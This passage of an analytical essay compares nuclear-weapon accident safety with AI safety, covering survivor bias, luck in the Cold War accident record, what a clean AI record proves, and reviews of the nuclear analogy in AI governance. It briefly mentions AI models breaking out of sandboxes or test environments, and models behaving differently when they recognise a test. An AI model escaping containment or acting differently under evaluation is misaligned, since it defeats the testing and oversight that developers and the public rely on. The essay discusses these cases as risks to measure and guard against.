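Thomas makes the same point with a coin and a dog. Jacob flips a coin many times to find out how often it lands heads. His dog sometimes barks when it sees heads, but today it stays quiet. Once Jacob has counted the heads, the dog's silence is no further evidence about the coin. In the same way, once people have counted past eruptions, the fact that none was fatal is no further evidence of how often eruptions happen. A Martian who had watched Earth from a safe distance would have the same evidence as a human and should reach the same estimate. *Against Anthropic Shadow* had already made a similar argument about a planet where the colour of the sky takes the place of the observers' survival.

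The strongest objection to Thomas concerns how people should reason about which observer they are. In a forum thread that Rose (2024) opened on *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Lukas Finnveden worked through a case with two planets. Two standard rules for this kind of reasoning lowered the chance that the planets were dangerous from 50 per cent to 38.5 and 35.7 per cent, so survival is evidence of safety under both rules. Another participant replied that even the small difference between the results comes from a separate puzzle about how many people will ever live. Thomas's argument seems right, at least for practical purposes. Seventy-seven years without a nuclear war are weak evidence of safety because 77 is a small number, and survivor bias weakens that evidence only a little further.

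### Safety work, exposure or luck

The expected number of accidental detonations is the number of accidents multiplied by the chance of a detonation in each. Safety work lowers that chance, and reduced exposure lowers the number of accidents. Luck accounts for any difference between the expected number and the zero detonations that occurred.

How lucky the country was depends on how likely each accident was to cause a detonation. If the chance was 10 per cent, there was only a 3 per cent chance of getting through 32 accidents without a detonation, so the country was very lucky. If it was 1 per cent, the chance of getting through them all was 72 per cent, and the outcome was unsurprising. But a good outcome can be likely without being due to skill. Someone who plays Russian roulette once will probably live, even though the game is dangerous.

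The timing of the accidents is the best evidence about exposure. The list under Wellerstein's article implies about 31 accidents from 1950 to 1968 and one from 1969 to 1980, a roughly twentyfold fall in the annual rate. The fall began when airborne alert ended, years before warheads with enhanced nuclear detonation safety (ENDS) reached the stockpile. Better warheads therefore cannot explain it, and they do not stop aircraft from crashing. ENDS also cannot explain why there was no detonation before 1969.

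By examining a damaged weapon, investigators can learn which barrier prevented a detonation. In many early accidents it was the missing capsule, and at Goldsboro it was a switch. But they can examine only the weapons they recover, and they can't tell from one accident how often the same barrier would hold. Sandia's furnace tests provide some evidence about that, and they suggest that luck played a larger part than officials thought. They still can't show how likely a real crash was to end in a detonation.

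Ideally, we would compare countries that had similar numbers of accidents but different warheads. Russian archives might make that comparison possible for the Cold War, but they are closed.

The most likely explanation for the lack of a catastrophe depends on the period. In the early 1950s, the missing capsules were enough protection. Since 1968, few weapons have been in serious accidents. For about a decade in between, the United States flew large numbers of sealed-pit weapons with simple switches, and luck probably mattered most in those years. The accidents that ENDS protects against have mostly not happened since then, but that is no argument against it, because nobody could be sure they would stay so rare. Worry about accidents was also one reason for ending the flights, so the reduced exposure is not entirely separate from safety work.

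### AI's clean record

Hundreds of millions of people have used AI chatbots since late 2022, and no AI system has caused a catastrophe comparable to a nuclear explosion. But this record covers only four years, and going four years without a catastrophe is consistent with an annual risk of up to 53 per cent.

The record looks much better when counted in uses. A billion uses without a catastrophe would mean a risk of at most 3 in a billion per use. But the number of uses is also growing. If people used AI ten times as much next year as in all previous years combined, the same bound would allow an average of up to 30 catastrophes that year.

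A more serious problem is that developers keep replacing the models. Suppose that a company has released six generations without a catastrophe. If all generations were equally dangerous, the rule would give an upper limit of 39 per cent for the seventh's risk. If instead each generation is twice as dangerous as the one before, the seventh is slightly more dangerous than the first six combined, and the upper limit rises to 95 per cent. These limits are not estimates of the real danger. But a clean record provides almost no evidence about the next model if capability, and the danger with it, is growing fast enough.

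The early nuclear accidents are also weak evidence that the bombs' switches were safe, because a bomb without its capsule could not cause a nuclear explosion in a crash, however bad its switches were. Similarly, a chatbot that does not know how to make a dangerous virus cannot teach anyone to make one, even if its safeguards are useless. Its clean record reflects its lack of knowledge, and the safeguards are not really tested until a later model has that knowledge.

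The three explanations of the nuclear record apply to AI as well. A company's models may have done no serious harm because its safeguards work, because the models lacked the ability or access to do it, or because nobody happened to try. Developers can distinguish these explanations better than nuclear engineers could, because they can test a model with its safeguards switched off. If the model still cannot cause serious harm, the safeguards explain little of its record. If it can, developers can switch the safeguards back on and count how many attempts they stop.

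Developers can also replay a near miss by putting the model they plan to release in the situation where an older one broke out of its sandbox, and running it 3,000 times. If it never breaks out, the rule of three puts an upper bound of about 0.1 per cent on the risk in that situation. The result holds only for situations much like the test, and only if the model does not behave differently because it recognises the test. Running the test can also be dangerous, since the attack on Hugging Face began in a test of this kind.

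## How AI differs from nuclear weapons

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, reviewed 43 studies that draw lessons for governing AI from nuclear history. She found that researchers use the comparison in several ways that don't depend on close similarity, although critics usually object that AI and nuclear weapons have too little in common.

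Hatz searched academic databases and the web for English-language work, using terms such as "arms control" and "atoms for peace", and then checked the reference lists of the studies found. The review included only studies that were mainly about AI's risks or governance, engaged seriously with a nuclear case or theory, and made recommendations. These criteria somewhat favour studies that find the comparison useful, because people who think nuclear history has nothing to teach will rarely study a nuclear case closely and base recommendations on it.

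Some studies examine the early history of nuclear technology, including the physicist Leo Szilard's attempts to keep fission research secret, which had limited success at best. Others apply ideas from nuclear strategy. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, for example, adapt mutual assured destruction into "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which no country tries to become dominant because its rivals could attack its computing infrastructure. Many studies examine whether AI needs something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear programmes. Newer studies cover safety regulation within one country, drawing on how reactors, aircraft, medicines and finance are regulated.

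According to Hatz, Cold War theory gives researchers precise terms for describing how AI rivalry differs, failed nuclear policies show them mistakes to avoid, and old plans for international control make bold proposals easier to discuss. Finding out why a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI is also useful. But this is weak support for the nuclear comparison in particular, since almost any comparison teaches something to a reader who examines the differences, and politicians who hear that AI is "like the bomb" may not examine them.

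Hardly any of this work is about keeping warheads from exploding by accident. None of Hatz's four areas covers it, and the closest study is Jeffrey Ding's, on sharing safety technology with rivals. Critics who say the nuclear comparison fails are therefore mostly thinking of treaties, inspections and deterrence, and their objections may be stronger or weaker when applied to the lessons of warhead safety.

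### Companies in place of governments

President Kennedy needed only his signature to order coded locks for the American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO in 1962, and Carl Walske set the safety limits for new warheads in a single letter in 1968. Nobody has that kind of power over AI. At the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable in February 2026, several participants complained that people in Washington keep invoking the Manhattan Project although the government is "not the sole, or even primary, builder" of AI systems. The government therefore cannot manage them through secrecy and direct control. According to the roundtable's report, investment in AI data centres exceeds $400 billion, compared with less than $50 billion for the entire Manhattan Project.

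*The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons's September 2026 essay in War on the Rocks, also criticises treating AI as a new Manhattan Project. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme for AI like the Manhattan Project, and a few months later the energy secretary called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons recalls that Einstein came to regret signing the 1939 letter that warned President Roosevelt of a possible German bomb. Allied investigators learned in late 1944 that Germany was far from having one, but the American project went on, so a race can continue after the rival has dropped out. Gibbons wants the government to gain time instead, for example by delaying the release of more capable models.

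Competition makes it harder for AI companies to slow down. In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, Kluth compares them to players in a prisoner's dilemma, because they would all be better off slowing down but can't trust each other to do it. Players who face this dilemma repeatedly can sometimes come to cooperate, and Kluth thinks this happened in the Cold War. But he considers AI too unstable for that and more like the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and crash if neither swerves.

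Competition can even cause a safety advance to increase risk, according to a theoretical model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe that Hatz describes. As an invented example, suppose a new method halves the risk of releasing any given AI model. If a company responds by releasing a less mature AI model that would have been three times as risky without the method, the public faces 1.5 times the original risk.

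Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Companies Could Learn Safety Lessons from the History of Nuclear Weapons* replies that state control did not prevent nuclear accidents either. In 1945 and 1946, two physicists at Los Alamos, a government laboratory under military guard, died after experiments with the same plutonium core. The article suggests that regulation and international cooperation would therefore do little for AI safety. That conclusion is too strong, because nobody knows how many more accidents there would have been without rules.

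Private ownership of AI mainly weakens the lessons that depend on a chain of command. A legislature can still bind every company in its country, though it acts more slowly than a president can. It also has the advantage of judging the companies' work rather than its own. The American government built the bombs, held them and decided whether they were safe, which is part of the reason Bob Peurifoy's warnings took so long to have any effect.

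### Uranium can be counted

Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment headed one section of his background paper for the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable "fissile material is not compute". Only two isotopes, one of uranium and one of plutonium, are suitable for the core of a bomb. Inspectors can account for all such material in a country, and they know roughly how much is dangerous. The IAEA's thresholds are 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Nobody can give an equivalent number of chips, because the danger of an AI model also depends on its data, design and training.

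Other researchers think controls on chips could still be partly effective, since advanced chips are physical objects that few companies can make. Girish Sastry and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, make this case but concede that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material and that the release of a model's weights could undermine the controls. Mauricio Baker, who studied how governments verified nuclear treaties, thinks verifying an AI treaty might be no harder if verification focuses on hardware and governments develop the methods early enough.

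These differences matter a great deal for treaties and custody, but much less for design. A good safety switch works whether or not a thief can copy the weapon. Copying does let a bad design do more harm, because a trick that gets past the safeguards on one copy of a model will probably work on a million others the same day. But a company that has kept its weights to itself can also correct every copy within days once it knows how, whereas refitting older warheads took many years.

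### One job or thousands

Critics of the comparison, including Klyman and Piliero (2024) in *AI and the A-bomb*, object that AI is a general-purpose technology with uses throughout the economy, while nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military hardware. A warhead may spend thirty years in a bunker, and its designers can keep a safety barrier closed for all that time because there is only one reason to open it. An AI model is useful only when people are using it. Klyman and Piliero note that ChatGPT had a million users within days of its release and 100 million within months.

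The always/never problem is harder for AI because AI is used constantly. A safeguard that wrongly blocks one use in a thousand would make one warhead in a thousand fail, which a military could probably accept. At an AI company handling a billion requests a day, the same safeguard would block a million legitimate ones, and the company would soon want to loosen it.

The harm that an AI safeguard should prevent is also harder to define. Walske could define a nuclear detonation in one sentence, with a threshold equivalent to 4 pounds of TNT. Harm from AI could take many forms, some gradual. *Today's AI Threat*, from the Stanford research centre CISAC, therefore compares AI to nuclear winter, the global cooling that could follow a nuclear war, rather than to the war itself. The effects of a nuclear winter would spread through the climate and food supply in ways that are hard to foresee. A regulator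 can hardly cap the yearly probability of a harm with no clear beginning or agreed definition.

The roundtable's participants dealt with this by wanting people to specify the system, its function and the role of the humans before judging the risk, rather than judge AI as a whole. Some of the nuclear lessons then still apply. A company cannot put a strong link in front of every question to a chatbot, but it can put something similar in front of a few actions, such as opening a valve in a chemical plant. Those actions are rare and easy to define, so they are much more like arming a warhead.

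### How well engineers can predict a failure

Specialists understand what a nuclear explosion does far better than they understand what an advanced AI model might do. Participants at the Federation of American Scientists' event called models "spiky", meaning very good at some tasks and unexpectedly poor at others, so it is hard to certify a model's overall quality. Warhead designers could rely on solder to melt at the same temperature every time, and they did not have to plan for a fire that could search for weaknesses in their safeguards.

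But even nuclear weapons were only partly understood. Physicists knew how a bomb explodes long before engineers knew how one behaves in a fire. Sandia made progress by relying on a few parts that its engineers could understand completely.

Where an AI system has parts with known properties, its developers can also use those properties to argue that it is safe. In a 2025 article that Hatz covers, Judge, Nitzberg and Russell recommend formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, where it is feasible. It can work for a small program that controls access to a network, but nobody knows how to do it for a whole language model, partly because nobody can define harmless behaviour mathematically. This is probably the most serious difference between AI and nuclear weapons, because the warhead designers' best argument relied on the known properties of a component.

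### How long a design lasts

Nuclear weapons stay in service for decades, so a testing programme that takes two years to reveal a defect is still worth running. An AI company may have replaced its model several times in those two years. Hatz suspects that even the most relevant historical comparison may change faster than researchers can study it.

The fast replacement of AI models weakens anything that depends on long service, including track records, slow refits and surveillance of ageing parts. It does less harm to procedures. For example, a rule that lets on-call staff stop a test can pass from one model to the next without much change. Each new model also gives developers a chance to build in a safeguard from the start. Sandia's engineers lost such a chance when the government cancelled the B77 bomb.

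Toby Ord, a philosopher who studied the Manhattan Project, gives another reason to start safety work early. Soviet spies got important ideas out of Los Alamos despite its strict security. Ord concludes that a leading AI project could not keep its ideas secret either, and that rivals would stay close behind. A developer who leaves safety work until just before building a very powerful system may have very little time for it.

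### Without a Hiroshima

The bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945 showed the world what an atomic bomb could do, but AI has had no comparable moment. A September 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay, which the Azerbaijani news site Minval carried in Russian, argues that the recent escapes of AI models from their test environments are too remote from most people's lives, and have done too little damage so far, to create lasting political pressure for oversight.

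Panda thinks AI may never have a single defining event like Hiroshima, and may instead spread gradually, as electricity and aviation did. Dumbacher (2025), in *The Path of Most Resistance*, likewise expects artificial general intelligence to follow the path of other technologies that do not work through physical force. Even a sudden breakthrough could be hard to recognise. When the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, American aircraft detected radioactive particles, but analysts disagreed about whether they came from a weapon, and President Truman apparently still had doubts long afterwards.

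Experts also disagree about how dangerous AI is. *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, a paper from the Finnish research institute FIIA, reports that some see little hard evidence that AI threatens human existence. They think the nuclear parallel distracts from more realistic problems, such as a fault in an AI system that runs part of a country's infrastructure.

But Hiroshima produced less agreement than this contrast suggests. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put all dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve the American lead, and Homeland Security News Wire notes that China has recently read calls for an AI slowdown in much the same way. The Non-Proliferation Treaty did not come into force until 1970.

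AI has had no equivalent of Hiroshima, which is a serious obstacle to treaties. But Hiroshima showed what a bomb could do when used deliberately, and it did not convince officials that one might go off by accident. Peurifoy and his colleagues had to make warheads safer without an accidental detonation to point to, so they were in much the same position as AI safety researchers today.

### Does the comparison flatter the nuclear record?

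The *Foreign Affairs* essay also argues that people who want to copy nuclear governance give the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the IAEA's inspectors too much credit for limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. In 1963 Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have them within a decade, and today only nine do. But South Korea and Taiwan gave up their programmes under American pressure, and Sweden and Switzerland did so because of the cost. South Africa built six warheads and dismantled them as apartheid was ending. The treaty did not stop India, Israel, Pakistan or North Korea, which were determined to have the bomb.

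The essay questions the usual explanation that hotlines, arms control and careful deterrence have prevented nuclear war, because in October 1962 a Soviet submarine came close to using a nuclear torpedo against American ships. Digi24's Romanian version takes its title, *Norocul se poate epuiza*, from the warning that luck can run out.

This is a strong objection to treating the nuclear order as a proven design, but a weaker one to learning from its failures. The Goldsboro accident shows how the break-up of one aircraft can defeat several safeguards, whether or not the country was lucky that day. However, luck makes it harder to know which habits to copy. If an organisation got through a dangerous period mostly by chance, another that imitates it may copy its risks along with its safeguards.

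LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue in the October podcast episode *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* that governing AI domestically is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks, as it was with nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons may not be the best example for governing AI domestically.

### Reactors and airliners

Civil nuclear power and aviation are more like AI than nuclear weapons are, in that companies in the United States and many other countries run them for profit and sell something useful to the public. Regulators in these countries can ground an aircraft or shut down a reactor. Several studies in Hatz's review recommend similar oversight for AI, by one outside body that has technical expertise and follows a system from development through to use. Some propose letting private auditors check a company's management and security, while a public body runs the tests that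 matter most for safety.

Nuclear power also offers a model for compensation. Special laws often make a reactor's operator liable for an accident, even if a supplier's faulty part caused it, so victims know whom to sue. These laws also often require insurance and limit the total the operator has to pay. An AI law could copy this, but the limit would give companies less reason to prevent the worst accidents, because they would not pay for damage above it.

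Aviation's great advantage is that it has so much data. Airlines make roughly 40 million flights a year, so by the rule of three, one month without a fatal accident is enough to show that the fatal accident rate is below about one in a million flights. Investigators also learn from each crash, and the industry survives to use what they find. AI developers already have plenty of small failures to learn from the same way.

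Reactors provide much less data. The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, with two very large releases of radioactive material, at Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is one release per 10,000 reactor-years, a hundred times the American benchmark of one per million. Neither plant was American, but even with no releases, 20,000 reactor-years would be far too few to confirm the benchmark. Reactor regulators therefore depend on analysis for the worst accidents, much as Sandia does.

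Hatz finds the research on domestic regulation quite optimistic. Some of that optimism depends on conditions that AI lacks. In aviation, for example, designs change slowly and everyone agrees on what a safe landing is.

### The case for the bomb as a precedent

A plane crash kills hundreds of people at most, while a nuclear war could kill billions, and some researchers fear that AI could too. Chakravorti (2026), writing in *Foreign Policy*, argues that AI should be compared to nuclear weapons, not to electrification or the Industrial Revolution. Chakravorti's reasons include systemic risk, the need for coordination, and early years of brinkmanship and inadequate institutions. According to Hatz, researchers who compare AI to nuclear weapons often rely on the scale of the possible harm, because no other technology has forced governments to think about global catastrophe for so long.

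Nuclear weapons are a useful comparison because they combine enormous stakes with owners who want the technology ready for use, rivals who may get ahead, and a disaster that has not yet happened. Scale alone is not a good enough reason for the comparison, since a large asteroid could also kill billions, but we can't learn anything from one about managing a company. Airlines also have to balance safety against other goals, but they can measure how well they are doing.

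Whether engineers can learn from accidents or must anticipate them depends mainly on whether society could recover from the failure. If a faulty AI system cuts off a city's electricity for a day, investigators can treat it like a plane crash, publish what went wrong and have every operator fix it. After a failure that killed most of humanity, it would be too late to apply the lesson, so engineers would have to work out beforehand what might go wrong, as Sandia's did. One company can face both kinds of risk, and it would be a mistake to treat a good record on recoverable failures as evidence about catastrophic ones.
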